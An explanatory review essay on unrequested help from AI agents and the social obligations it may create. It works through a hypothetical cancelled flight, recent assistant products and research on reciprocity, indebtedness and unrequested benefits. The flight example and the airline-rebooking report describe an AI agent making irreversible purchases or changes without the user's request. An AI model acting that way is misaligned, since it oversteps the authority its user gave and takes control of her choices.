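# Unsolicited help from AI agents and the social obligations it creates

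## What it means for an AI agent to help before being asked

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) gives the example of email. A chatbot can help someone word a message, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's note, work out what the user might want to reply, and send it. Earlier digital assistants waited for a command, but many agents now also act on their own estimate of what the user needs. This produces unrequested help, which an agent gives or offers before the recipient asks. Researchers also call it anticipatory, proactive or unsolicited help, and some studies call its opposite, requested help, reactive.

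An unrequested favour from another person can make the recipient feel indebted, or leave them with a gift that is awkward to return. Few researchers have directly tested whether help from software has the same effects.

### A cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels a woman's evening flight to a city where she has a meeting the next day. Her agent can read her email and calendar and pay with her card. It sees the cancellation notice before she does, and she has not asked it for help. It could do any of the following.

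| Step | What the agent does | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Leaves the notice in her inbox | She has no seat and may not know it |
| Report | Tells her that the airline has cancelled | She has no seat, but she knows |
| Offer | Names a 6 a.m. flight and asks whether to book it | She has no seat |
| Hold | Reserves a seat on the 6 a.m. flight until midnight, then tells her | The hold lapses and she has no seat |
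| Buy | Pays for a non-refundable 6 a.m. ticket, then tells her | She has paid and has a seat |

The rows show increasing levels of initiative, or how far an agent goes without being asked, from staying silent to completing an action that nobody can undo. In the first three rows, the agent at most offers help and waits for a yes. In the last two, it provides help by doing the work first and then presenting the result.

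The right-hand column shows the default, the outcome that stands if a person does nothing. Only the purchase changes it. A held seat is finished work, but if she ignores it, she is in the same position as she was after the cancellation. An experimenter who compares an offer with a completed purchase therefore changes both whether the work is finished and what the default is. If people accept the purchase more often, the experimenter cannot tell which change caused it.

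Researchers have proposed several scales of proactivity, which divide the levels differently. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reviews some of them. Kraus and colleagues used four levels, which they called none, notification, suggestion and intervention. The first three match the first three rows of the table, while intervention covers both holding and buying. Meurisch and colleagues used three categories: reactive systems, which need a command; proactive systems, which alert or recommend but leave the action to the user; and autonomous systems, which act without confirmation. Peng and colleagues, who studied a service robot that supports people's decisions, counted a robot as highly proactive if it either suggested an action or took it. Results from that scale therefore can't separate the effect of offering help from the effect of providing it.

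It can also be unclear whether someone has asked for help. The woman set the agent up and gave it her card, but a general permission to act is not a request for this ticket. If she had once told it to book the next flight whenever an airline cancels, the purchase would count as help she had requested in advance. If she had only mentioned that she hates to be late, the agent would have a preference to act on but no request. Kraus and colleagues use the term "explicit anticipation" for acting on a stated preference like this, and they contrast it with "implicit anticipation", where a system acts on data it has gathered automatically. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people can more easily understand an action based on something they said.

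Something close to the last row already happens, although the airline runs the software and the passenger never chose it. *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026) describes AURA, an American Airlines tool that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them before they do. In August 2026 the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen complained publicly that the airline had changed his itinerary without asking. Beverly Hallberg, a media consultant, replied that the same thing had happened to her that day, and that she had spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning to get her original booking restored. In both cases the connecting flight was also late, so the software's prediction was wrong. American says the technology has cut customers' average delay to their final destination by 25 percent since 2023. Both complaints were about control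 over the booking, and neither passenger mentioned owing the airline anything, but two complaints don't show how most passengers react.

### Assistants that act unprompted in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released personal assistants that offer help without being asked. Meta launched Muse on September 8, OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, reports Mark Zuckerberg's figure that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent within about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them use it on a given day. Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises unprompted suggestions, such as a grocery list made from a recipe video that the person saved on Instagram. OpenAI says dots "find ways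 to help before you ask". In an example from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has fallen by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that dots became available to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan on December 2. Duet checks a user's connected accounts every few hours for things like unpaid invoices and drafts the reminders without waiting for a prompt.

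Google's Daily Brief, which Li (2026) covered in September in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, belongs at the reporting step. Tasks in Gemini goes much further. It can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026), and *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced in November that Google was making it free in six countries. But users hand it the tasks, so most of what it does is requested help. In the workplace, Anthropic's Claude Tag works in a team's channels on Slack, a messaging service. Quartz (2026) described an "ambient mode" in which it passes on relevant updates from elsewhere in the organisation and returns to stalled tasks. Knowing when to keep quiet is the hard part. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* gives the example of two engineers who are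 chasing the same bug from opposite ends, neither of whom has asked for anything. The company claims that Claude is now roughly 30% better at determining when to step in unprompted and when not to.

AI agents take the initiative partly because many people do not know what to ask for. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, an investor's account of using Muse and Dots, treats unprompted nudges as the cure for this "blank page" problem, but warns that too many will annoy people into switching the service off. Siegler's own nudges are modest, such as a reminder to answer a message by its deadline or a set of old emails relevant to a question in a thread. Muse checks with the person before it sends an email or buys anything, and dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge (2026) noted at the launch in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. So the mainstream assistants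 mostly report, offer and prepare drafts, and they normally need approval to make a purchase. That may change, as Siegler writes that many early adopters already let their agents finish certain tasks in the background. Other companies can also restrict what agents do. On November 11 United Airlines banned AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. If the woman were rebooking with United, her agent could offer her a new flight but not book it.

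### Three effects that can occur separately

Unrequested help might leave the woman feeling indebted, make it harder for her to refuse, or lead her to take a trip she would not have chosen. In everyday life these effects tend to occur together. A friend queues for an hour to get you a concert ticket, and you feel indebted, cannot bring yourself to say no, and spend the evening at a concert you would not have chosen. In the case of the cancelled flight, the three effects are easy to separate.

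Indebtedness is the uncomfortable feeling of owing something to a helper. Suppose an AI agent compares twelve flights and offers a woman the 6 a.m. one. She has already settled on the night train and declines at once. Later it bothers her that the search went to waste, so she gives the app a five-star rating to make up for it. She feels indebted even though declining took no effort and she travelled as she wished.

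Now suppose the agent holds the seat and posts her new arrival time in a thread with four colleagues, who start to plan breakfast around it. She feels nothing towards the software, but turning the seat down means explaining herself to her colleagues, so she puts it off until ten minutes before the hold lapses. Then she declines and takes the train. Refusing was hard even though she felt no debt to the agent and didn't end up taking a trip she didn't want.

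Suppose an AI agent buys a user a plane ticket without asking her. She reads the notification, thinks no more about it, and takes the flight. Refusing was never hard because she never considered it, and she doesn't feel she owes anyone anything. But if the agent had asked first, she would have taken the train. She has therefore drifted into the outcome rather than simply accepted it. This is hard to establish, though, because it depends on how she would have answered a question she was never asked.

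Each effect therefore needs its own measurement. To study indebtedness, researchers can ask people how much they feel they owe or observe whether they return the favor, though people also return favors for other reasons. To study difficulty in refusing, they can ask people how hard it is to say no or, less directly, compare how often people turn down the same help when an agent offers it and when an agent provides it without asking. Measuring drift requires comparing what people accept with what they choose when asked beforehand. A high acceptance rate alone is consistent with any of the three effects, and also with the help having been good.

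Much of the existing research on proactive AI measured effects other than social obligation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, ran a randomised experiment on how a programming assistant that makes unasked suggestions affects programmers' productivity and experience of using it, and found significant benefits. Ghosh and colleagues showed 50 participants videos of a team meeting that included an AI, and asked about ownership of the work, positive and negative feelings, job meaningfulness and satisfaction, and roles in the team. On the whole, the responses favoured a less proactive AI. Both results can hold, since a tool can speed up work and still make it feel less like one's own. Neither is evidence about whether unasked help creates an obligation.

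### Gratitude, indebtedness and real debts

Gratitude is the pleasant feeling of appreciating a helper, and it can occur without any sense of owing. One traveller may be delighted to find the new ticket, while another is uneasy until she has done something in return. They could still get the same score on a questionnaire that measures only thankfulness. A "thank you" typed to an agent is also poor evidence of indebtedness, because it may express gratitude or just good manners.

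A felt obligation is a person's sense that she ought to repay, accept or go along because of help she has received, whether or not she owes anything. In the case of the purchased ticket, a user who authorised the agent to spend her money owes the fare but may feel no obligation. She may also feel that she ought to use the ticket because the agent went to such trouble, though it is hard to name anyone she owes this to, since she has already paid the developer's monthly fee.

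### Four views of what unrequested help does

Four accounts of human behaviour lead to different expectations about her.

- Every favour creates a debt: the norm of reciprocity, the social rule that people should help those who have helped them, is so ingrained that even a machine's help triggers it, and she will feel that she owes something for the ticket.
- Nobody owes a machine anything: a debt needs a creditor who gave something up, and since the agent gave up nothing she will treat the ticket as the output of a tool.
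- Unrequested help provokes resistance: a ticket she never asked for can bring on self-threat, the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence, and reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems to be under pressure, so she will be inclined to reject it.
- People keep what is already done: whatever she feels, she will probably fly at six because cancelling takes effort and doing nothing takes none, which matters a good deal for anticipatory design, the practice of designing products to predict what a user wants and decide or act for them, so that they face fewer choices.

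To decide between the debt view and the view that nobody owes a machine, we need to know whether people will give something up for a machine that has helped them, when they could walk away without any human losing out. When an agent buys a flight instead of just offering one, the resistance view predicts that more people will refuse, while the inertia view, that people keep what is already done, predicts that fewer will. The debt view also predicts fewer refusals, but for a different reason, so counting refusals cannot distinguish debt from inertia. It would help to know how people felt about the ticket and whether they keep it when cancelling is free and takes a single tap. If most still do, the effort of cancelling does not explain why.

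People may also attribute an agent's help to the person it acts for. If the woman's agent writes to a colleague and offers, unasked, to move the meeting, the colleague may see the offer as a favour from her and could well feel indebted to her, even if they would never feel indebted to software.

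## The view that every favour creates a debt

The belief that favours create debts dates back at least to the fourth century BC, when the Greek philosopher Democritus advised people to accept a favour only if they were ready to give back something greater (quoted in Greenberg, 1980, *A Theory of Indebtedness*). The case for this view rests on decades of research into how people respond to help from other people, although researchers have also run experiments on repayment with computers and robots.

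### The norm of reciprocity

In 1960 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued that the norm of reciprocity is a universal part of people's moral codes. *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity* (Belmi and Pfeffer, 2015) quotes his two requirements: people should return help, and they "should not injure those who have helped them". The second requirement may explain why turning down a favour can feel wrong before the helper has asked for anything, since a refusal can hurt someone who has gone to some trouble.

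People might follow this norm by calculating how much to give back, based on what the help was worth, how badly they needed it, and the helper's resources, motives and constraints. Or they might have absorbed the norm so thoroughly that a kindness triggers it almost automatically. The debt view can cover AI agents only if people follow the norm in this automatic way. If the woman with the cancelled flight calculated, she would probably conclude that she owed very little to an agent that had given nothing up.

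Some evidence supports the automatic version of this view. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, did a small favour for some of 166 undergraduates, then asked all of them to comply with a request, to see how far the norm of reciprocity works in private as well as in public. Belmi and Pfeffer cite this experiment, along with research on restaurant tipping, as evidence that people reciprocate even when they are anonymous. If that is right, people don't repay favours only to protect their reputations.

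The helper can also be an organisation. Goldstein, Griskevicius and Cialdini told some hotel guests that the hotel had already given money to an environmental group on its guests' behalf, and told others that it would donate part of its savings if guests reused their linen. More guests reused their linen when the donation had already been made, although nobody had asked them whether they wanted it. But the researchers measured only linen reuse, and guests might have reused it because they approved of the donation, without feeling any debt to the hotel. Many guests did not reuse their linen.

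### Regan's soft drink

The best-known evidence that people repay favours they never asked for is an experiment that Dennis Regan published in 1971. Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), a summary by psychology students at the University of Warwick, describes the procedure. Each of 81 men at Stanford University waited for the experiment to start with another man, who posed as a participant but worked for the experimenter. When a phone rang behind the secretary's desk, this accomplice answered it either pleasantly or with open hostility, to make the participant like or dislike him. The two men then sat apart in another room and rated paintings.

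During a break the accomplice left the room. In the favour condition he returned with two bottles of Coke, saying he had asked the experimenter if he could get one for himself and had brought one for the participant too. In the no-favour condition he returned with nothing. Regan also included a condition in which the experimenter gave both men a Coke, so that the participant got the same free drink but had no reason to feel he owed the accomplice. The accomplice then asked the participant to buy raffle tickets to help build a gym at his old high school.

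Participants bought an average of 1.73 tickets if the accomplice had brought them a Coke, 1.08 if the experimenter had, and 0.92 if they had received nothing. Those who got a Coke from the accomplice therefore bought about 60% more tickets than those who got one from the experimenter, so a better mood after a free drink can explain only a small part of the effect. The accomplice had also brought the drink without asking first, as the agent does when it buys the ticket.

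In Regan's experiment, the favour had a clear effect on ticket purchases, but liking had no detectable effect. Participants bought somewhat more tickets from the pleasant accomplice than from the hostile one in all three conditions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 81 men were spread over six combinations of favour and manner, with fewer than 14 in each on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of liking. The result is often taken to mean that people repay even those they dislike, but the small sample makes that conclusion less safe.

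The main measure was the number of tickets bought, which is a form of repayment. A key question in the questionnaire afterwards was how much the participant liked the other man. The evidence for a feeling of obligation is indirect. The favour raised sales, and neither mood nor liking seemed to account for the increase. The accomplice was also standing there when he asked, so some participants may have bought a ticket because it was awkward to refuse a man who had just bought them a drink. That would still be a social effect of the favour, but it depends on facing the person who did it.

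Later research supports the finding that favours make people more likely to agree to a request, but researchers disagree about why. *The path from favors to compliance*, a thesis from Michigan State University, cites Regan's experiment and two others as evidence of the effect between strangers. *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (Shaw, 2008) notes that Goei and colleagues ran a similar test in 2003 and concluded that favours work mainly because people come to like the person who does them.

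Shaw tried to separate the two explanations by varying liking and obligation independently. Students arriving for an experiment met someone shelving books, who walked them to a new room and asked them to come back later to help with the shelving. In one experiment, with 60 students, the helper then bumped into a stranger and apologised, swore or said nothing. In another, also with 60, the helper made the favour seem small by calling the walk a welcome break, or large by complaining that showing people the way all day had left no time for work. From three experiments, Shaw concluded that if people dislike the helper, no amount of obligation will make them comply. That contradicts the usual reading of Regan. Neither study is large enough to settle the matter, so the claim that people repay favours from those they dislike is much less secure than the claim that people repay favours in general.

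### What determines the size of a debt

Greenberg set out to explain why some favours create larger debts than others. In this theory indebtedness means an obligation to repay a benefit, which makes it closer to felt obligation than to discomfort alone. The size of the debt is a weighted sum:

I = x₁B + x₂C

Here I is indebtedness, B is the recipient's net benefit, C is the helper's net cost, and x₁ and x₂ are the weights people give to B and C. The recipient's beliefs about the helper's motive and about who started the exchange also raise or lower indebtedness.

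A helper can create a debt without giving anything up. If an AI agent gets a woman a seat on a plane and gives up nothing to do it, she still benefits. How much she feels she owes depends on whether people mainly count what they gained or what the helper lost.

Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome*, examined both this question and the effect of asking for help. They had 149 students at the University of Pittsburgh imagine that they were writing a history paper and that a classmate had borrowed a key book from the library. In the requested version, the student phoned and asked to borrow it. In the offered version, the classmate suggested lending it and brought it round. In the imposed version, the student said the book wasn't needed, and the classmate brought it anyway.

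The story ended in one of two ways. In one, the book saved the student five hours of work, with little inconvenience to the classmate. In the other, the book was useless, and the classmate, who had left some notes in it, lost five hours of work and did badly in an exam. A week later, the classmate asked for help finding references. Participants rated how obligated they felt from 1 to 10, and how much time they would give on a ten-point scale from less than an hour to more than eight hours.

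| Average rating | Requested | Offered | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation after successful help | 6.36 | 5.88 | 5.80 |
| Obligation after failed, costly help | 6.38 | 4.80 | 4.65 |
| Time they would give after successful help | 3.28 | 4.00 | 4.44 |
| Time they would give after failed, costly help | 2.88 | 2.32 | 2.39 |

Overall, people felt more obligated when they had asked for the book than when the classmate had offered it. Greenberg and Saxe suggest that people use their own behaviour to judge how much they needed help, reasoning along the lines of "If I asked for it, I must have needed it". Someone who had said no to the book would have little reason to think they needed it.

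This result is compatible with Regan's if unrequested help creates a debt, but a smaller one than requested help does. Regan found that people repaid more after an unrequested favour than after no favour, while Greenberg and Saxe found that people felt less obligation after unrequested help than after requested help. The ratings fit this explanation, since even students who had turned down a useful book put their obligation at 5.80, well above the bottom of the scale. However, Greenberg and Saxe had no condition in which the classmate did nothing, so some of that 5.80 may be what students would feel towards any classmate short of time. In some circumstances, an unwanted favour can also make people less willing to help.

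After successful help, students said they would give the most time when the book was imposed and the least when they had requested it, the reverse of the order for obligation. Greenberg and Saxe did not test whether the difference between imposed and requested help was larger than chance would produce, and the students were only imagining what they would do. Still, it would be unwise to assume that people who feel more obligated will repay more.

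The students would give more time after help that worked and required little sacrifice from the helper than after help that failed and required a lot. The obligation ratings leaned the same way, though less clearly. Both results suggest that the recipient's benefit counts for more than the helper's sacrifice. But other research suggests that the sacrifice matters. When 300 American adults imagined missing the last bus and getting a lift home from a colleague, they felt more indebted and more obligated to repay if the colleague gave up more to help, though they were no more grateful. The researchers also tried to vary the benefit of the lift, but participants rated it as very helpful in every version, so the experiment cannot show how much benefit matters.

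If people feel indebted mainly because of how much a favour helps them, a well-chosen ticket could be enough to make the woman feel indebted to the AI agent. If the feeling depends mainly on what the helper gave up, she should feel little debt to software that gave up nothing, unless she imagines that it went to some effort.

Greenberg and Saxe also draw on earlier experiments to rank help by what prompted it. The obligation to repay is weakest when someone helps by chance or because of a job, stronger when the helper chose to help, and strongest when the recipient asked. An agent that books a flight because its developer built it to do so seems closer to a person doing a job than to a friend who decides to help.

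### Guilt and obligation as separate routes to repayment

Researchers working with Chinese students have developed a more detailed model, in which indebtedness is a mixture of guilt and obligation. What the recipient feels depends on why they think the helper acted. If the helper seems to care, the recipient feels grateful, but also guilty about having been a burden. If the helper seems to expect something back, the recipient feels obligated. All three feelings encourage repayment, but gratitude makes people more likely to accept help in the first place, while guilt and obligation make them less likely to accept it.

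In a survey, 1,619 students at Zhengzhou University described occasions when they had accepted or rejected help. Those who reported more guilt or more obligation also reported more indebtedness. Asked where indebtedness comes from in daily life, 92% mentioned guilt about burdening the helper, and 39% mentioned pressure to repay because of the helper's ulterior motives. Students who had rejected help said they would have felt more guilt, obligation and indebtedness, and less gratitude, if they had taken it.

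The researchers then tested the model in a game with 108 students. In each round, a student faced 20 seconds of electric shocks. An anonymous partner had been given 20 yuan, worth about $2.70, and could spend some of it to shorten the pain. The student had 25 yuan and could send any part of it back. Before each round, the student learned either that the partner knew repayment was possible or that the partner thought it was impossible, in which case any help looked generous. Students could in fact repay in both cases. They could refuse the help in half of the rounds and had to accept it in the rest.

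A partner who spends 10 yuan shows how the model works.

- **Expected repayment.** If the partner knew that repayment was possible, the model assumes that the student thinks the partner wants 10 yuan back. If the partner thought it was impossible, the figure is zero.
- **Obligation.** This is the expected repayment as a share of the student's own 25 yuan, so it is 0.4 when repayment was possible and zero when it was not.
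- **Perceived care.** This starts with the share of the money that the partner gave up, which is 0.5. Any expected repayment reduces it, by an amount that depends on how suspicious the student is. A student who counts half of the expected repayment against the partner would put care at (10 − 5) / 20, or 0.25.
- **The decision.** The student weighs obligation and the feelings that come from perceived care against the wish to keep the money. Some people give more weight to care and others to obligation.

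As the model predicted, students reported more obligation, less guilt and less gratitude when they knew that their partner might get something back. They felt indebted in both cases, but slightly more so when the partner had expected nothing. They sent back more money when the partner had spent more, and the model accounted for about 79% of the variation in repayment. The researchers repeated the game with 53 students in a brain scanner, without the option to refuse, and found the same pattern of behaviour. Obligation was associated with activity in regions that people use to think about what others intend, while the feelings tied to care were associated with activity in largely different regions.

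Students refused help in 37% of the rounds in which the partner knew about repayment, compared with 30% of the rounds in which the partner did not. Refusing saved the partner's money, so a student could avoid a debt by saying no. Someone who dislikes owing favours might turn down an agent's offer to book a flight for the same reason. Once the agent has bought the ticket, refusing no longer saves anyone money. The debt view may therefore predict more refusals of offers and fewer refusals of finished work. However, the evidence on refusals is weaker than the evidence on repayment. The full model predicted about 80% of the decisions to accept or refuse, but it did not clearly beat simpler versions that left out either care or obligation.

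All of the participants were Chinese students, and the researchers suggest that guilt may play a larger part in East Asia than in the West. A computer program had chosen every partner's contribution in the game in advance, but the students believed that people had made the decisions. They felt guilty or obligated because of intentions they attributed to those people. If they had known that a program was responsible, then under the model they would have felt this way only if they believed that the program cared about them or wanted its money back.

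### Whether the helper's motive matters

That model and Greenberg's theory both give motives a central role, but a replication of work by Jo-Ann Tsang seems to contradict them. In 2006 Tsang found that people felt more grateful for a favour, but not more indebted, when they thought the helper had good intentions. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, by Chan, Lim and colleagues, repeated two of Tsang's studies with 759 American students. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data.

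In one task, participants recalled a favour someone had done for them for either selfish or unselfish reasons. In the other, they imagined a friend giving them money for textbooks. Depending on the version, the friend was worried about them, wanted to borrow their car the following weekend, or had no stated motive but asked for the car later. The helper's motive accounted for about 33% of the variation in gratitude in the recall task and 16% in the textbook task, but no more than 1% of the variation in indebtedness in either task.

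On one interpretation, this supports the debt view. If people feel indebted whatever the helper's motive, the woman could feel she owed an agent something even if it didn't care about her. But Chan and colleagues measured indebtedness by averaging how "indebted" and how "obligated" people felt. In the shock game, people felt more obligation and less guilt when the helper expected repayment, and their overall indebtedness barely changed. Motive may also have changed the parts of indebtedness in opposite directions here, leaving the average unchanged. Chan and colleagues did find that motive had a large effect on how much repayment people thought the friend expected, and a moderate effect on how inclined they were to return the favour. They also cite a 2022 study by Welsh and colleagues, in which people felt less indebted to self-interested helpers than to kind ones.

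Even if a helper's motive makes no difference to how indebted people feel, they might not feel indebted to a helper with no motives at all. The friend who wanted the car was selfish, but was still a person who had handed over money.

### Favours that people did not repay

A failed replication raises a more basic problem for the debt view. In 2006 Bartlett and DeSteno reported that people who had received help were more willing to give it, and that gratitude explained why. Their experiment had not measured indebtedness, so some researchers suspected that it was the real cause. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* reports a replication that also measured indebtedness. Receiving help did not lead people to give more in return, and those who felt more grateful or more indebted behaved no differently from anyone else.

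The failed replication counts against the idea that every favour creates a debt, since people in it received help and did not repay it. But it is only one study, and it does not cancel out Regan's result or the repayments in the shock game, where people gave up real money. The replication also shows the danger of relying on imagined scenarios, which supply much of the evidence on obligation, because people may say they would feel bound to return a favour and then not return it.

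In five experiments, Belmi and Pfeffer found that people felt less obligated to return a favour when they imagined themselves in an organisation than in their personal lives, partly because they were less likely to think that the helper's motives were genuine. Someone who helps you at work may simply be doing their job. Participants in an organisational setting also gave more weight to how useful the other person might be to them in future when deciding whether to return a favour. Two of the experiments measured behaviour as well as what people said, with similar results. If people treat an AI agent as they treat a colleague, they may not feel they owe it much. They would also have less self-interested reason to repay it, since the agent will be just as useful in future whether they do or not.

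## The view that nobody owes a machine anything

The claim that nobody owes a machine anything can mean two things. The woman with the cancelled flight might not feel indebted to her AI agent, which is a question for psychologists. Or she might have no duty to repay it, whatever she feels, which is a question for philosophers and lawyers. People who make the claim often mean both, but evidence that she doesn't feel indebted wouldn't show that she has no duty, or vice versa.

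### Help that costs the helper nothing

If indebtedness depends on what the helper gave up, people have little reason to feel indebted to an AI agent, which gives up neither sleep nor its own money when it searches for flights at midnight. In the missed-bus experiment, people felt more indebted to a colleague who gave up more to drive them home. It was one of three studies that the same researchers ran to separate indebtedness from gratitude. In their theory, a favour makes recipients feel indebted and want to even things up because they have gained from something the helper gave up. It also makes them feel grateful and want to get closer to the helper because it suggests that the helper may be worth knowing better.

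In the first study, 145 American adults described a recent occasion when someone had helped them. They rated how effortful, difficult, expensive, time-consuming, inconvenient and risky the help had been for the helper. The greater this burden, the more indebted they said they had felt. The usefulness of the help also mattered, but less. They felt more grateful when the help had been more useful, but not when it had been a greater burden. People who felt more indebted also felt more obligation to return the favour, while gratitude was not linked to that obligation once the researchers accounted for indebtedness.

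Another of the three studies bears on the common argument that nobody owes machines anything because they only do what their developers built them to do. The researchers asked 151 people to imagine struggling with an assignment in a new job. A busy colleague, David, stayed late to help, either because he volunteered or because the manager told him to. People felt more grateful to David and were keener to work with him again when he had volunteered, but they felt about equally indebted in both cases. So people can feel indebted to a helper who had no choice, at least if helping took up his evening. If the woman feels no debt to her agent, that is more likely because the agent gave nothing up than because it had no choice. However, a study of this size could have missed a small difference in indebtedness, and Greenberg and Saxe had ranked help given as part of a job among the weaker sources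 of obligation.

The missed-bus experiment exposes a weakness in the cost argument. Which version of the lift participants read about accounted for 50% of the variation in how costly they thought it was, but only 3% of the variation in how indebted they felt. Cost mattered, then, but most of the differences in indebtedness had some other source. No participant imagined help that was free to the helper, so it is a guess that indebtedness would fall to zero in that case. In Greenberg's formula, indebtedness also depends on the recipient's benefit, which remains even when the helper's cost is zero. All three studies also relied on what people said about remembered or imagined favours. In the failed replication that *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* describes, people who felt more indebted did not repay more.

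### Less fear of judgment

People may also feel less social pressure when the helper is software. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, studied emotional support after minor unpleasant experiences such as a rude remark. They first surveyed 199 American workers, who rated humans' capacity to judge people negatively at 6.20 on a seven-point scale and AI's at 3.76.

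In the first experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a university bookstore after a traffic jam, and heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them about it. They wrote about this to a coworker or an AI system, then listened to a supportive reply, which was the same recording in both cases. Those who thought it came from an AI scored 3.00 out of 5 for fear of being judged by the support giver, compared with 3.45 for those who thought it came from a coworker. A second experiment with 1,099 people found a similar gap when the human was a stranger on a support hotline, so the awkwardness of confiding in a colleague cannot fully explain the difference. The gap appeared again when 448 people described their own bad encounters and received live replies from another person or a chatbot.

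Fear of judgment is different from indebtedness. You can be certain that an old friend won't think less of you and still feel that you owe her for the evening she spent listening. Raveendhran and Foulk measured fear of judgment, distress and views of the support, but not indebtedness. Their participants also wrote to the support giver first, so the help was closer to requested than unrequested. At most, the experiments suggest that one motive for repayment is weaker with AI. People sometimes return a favour because others would think badly of them if they didn't, and the woman is unlikely to worry about being judged by her booking software. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that this could change as people get used to AI and revise their expectations of it.

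### Favours between unequals

Reciprocity is usually taken to mean that when one colleague pays for coffee, the other pays next time. Chen and Saxe (2026) tested this in six experiments with 599 American adults, reported in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*. In the first, 59 people read 18 short stories about one character doing something generous for another, such as buying the coffee at a work meeting or cooking a meal and cleaning up afterwards. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the characters would expect various things to happen next time.

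| Relationship in the story | The other person gives next time | The same person gives again |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Equal | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| Unequal | 3.48 | 5.25 |

If the characters were equals, people leaned slightly towards expecting them to take turns. If one had more power, status or influence, people expected whoever had given before to give again, and by a much wider margin. In later experiments, this expectation was about equally strong whether the giver ranked higher or lower, and the same pattern held for familiar pairs such as a boss and an employee.

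The last two experiments paid people according to their choices. Participants imagined visiting a remote society and decided, in situations such as serving food or carrying heavy objects, whether to be generous or let a simulated partner do so. In the stricter version, they earned two points for receiving, one for giving, and nothing if both partners chose the same role. If one partner gave and the other received in the first round, participants usually kept the same roles with a partner of different rank, even when this meant giving again and earning less. With equals, they were about as likely to keep the roles as to swap them. Turn-taking was therefore fairly weak even in the relationships where it should be strong if the debt view is right.

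In earlier experiments, Chen and Saxe (2024), in *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships*, asked participants to judge why a character had returned a favour. The motive they rated highest was to show that the character wanted an equal relationship, ahead of helping the other person, evening out the benefits or gaining in the long run. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Saxe suggests that people in many intimate or hierarchical relationships don't keep track of turns because following a precedent is easier.

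Few people would want to show a booking agent that they regard it as an equal. If they treat it as they would a person of different rank, its unrequested help should make them expect more help rather than feel indebted. Once the agent has rebooked one cancelled flight, the woman may assume it will rebook the next, stop checking for cancellations herself, and be annoyed with the agent if she ends up stranded. This would hold whether she thought of it as a servant or an expert, since the pattern was the same for helpers of lower and higher rank.

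This is an inference, because all the characters in the stories were people. Chen and Saxe also measured who people thought would give next, not who felt indebted. A niece can expect her aunt to keep paying for lunch and still feel indebted to her.

### Receiving a benefit and accepting it

Philosophers have debated unrequested benefits mainly because of what they might imply about the duties of citizens. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls had argued that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it their fair share of the work. Robert Nozick attacked this principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign every adult in the area, including you, a day to run it by playing records or telling stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought it obvious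 that you need not give up your day. Similarly, someone who decides to give you a book may not take your money to pay for it, even if you had nothing better to spend it on.

A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), replied that these examples work because the neighbour has received a benefit without accepting it. In Simmons's account, a person accepts a benefit only if they tried to get it or took it willingly and knowingly. A man who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, and then sneaks out at night to draw water from it, has accepted the benefit, so he owes them something even though he never agreed to the scheme.

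It matters here whether the agent offers help or simply provides it. If the agent offers the 6 a.m. flight and the woman says yes, she has clearly accepted its help. If it buys a non-refundable ticket while she is asleep, she has only received help, and it is less clear whether she accepts it by boarding the plane. She may be glad of the seat, or she may be flying only to avoid wasting the money, in which case she is hardly taking the benefit willingly.

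Even if she fully accepted the benefit, she would owe the software nothing. The man at the well owes his neighbours a share because they dug it, and the agent carried no comparable burden. Simmons similarly holds that a debt of gratitude arises only if the helper made some special effort or sacrifice, meant to help, and did not force the benefit on the recipient. An agent that buys a ticket without asking seems to make no special effort or sacrifice, and it may well be forcing the benefit on the recipient. It is harder to say whether the agent means to help, because people disagree about whether software can mean to do anything.

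This argument depends on the agent having nothing to lose. Someone who thinks AI systems have interests of their own could accept everything Simmons says and still conclude that people might one day owe an agent something.

### Unordered goods and uninvited services

Legislators have applied a similar idea to sellers. In the United States, the 1970 *Mailing of unordered merchandise* provision lets people treat goods posted to them without their request or consent as a gift. They may keep, use or throw away the goods "without any obligation whatsoever to the sender", who may not bill them or chase them for payment. Companies may post clearly marked free samples, and charities may post goods when asking for donations, but recipients can also keep these without paying.

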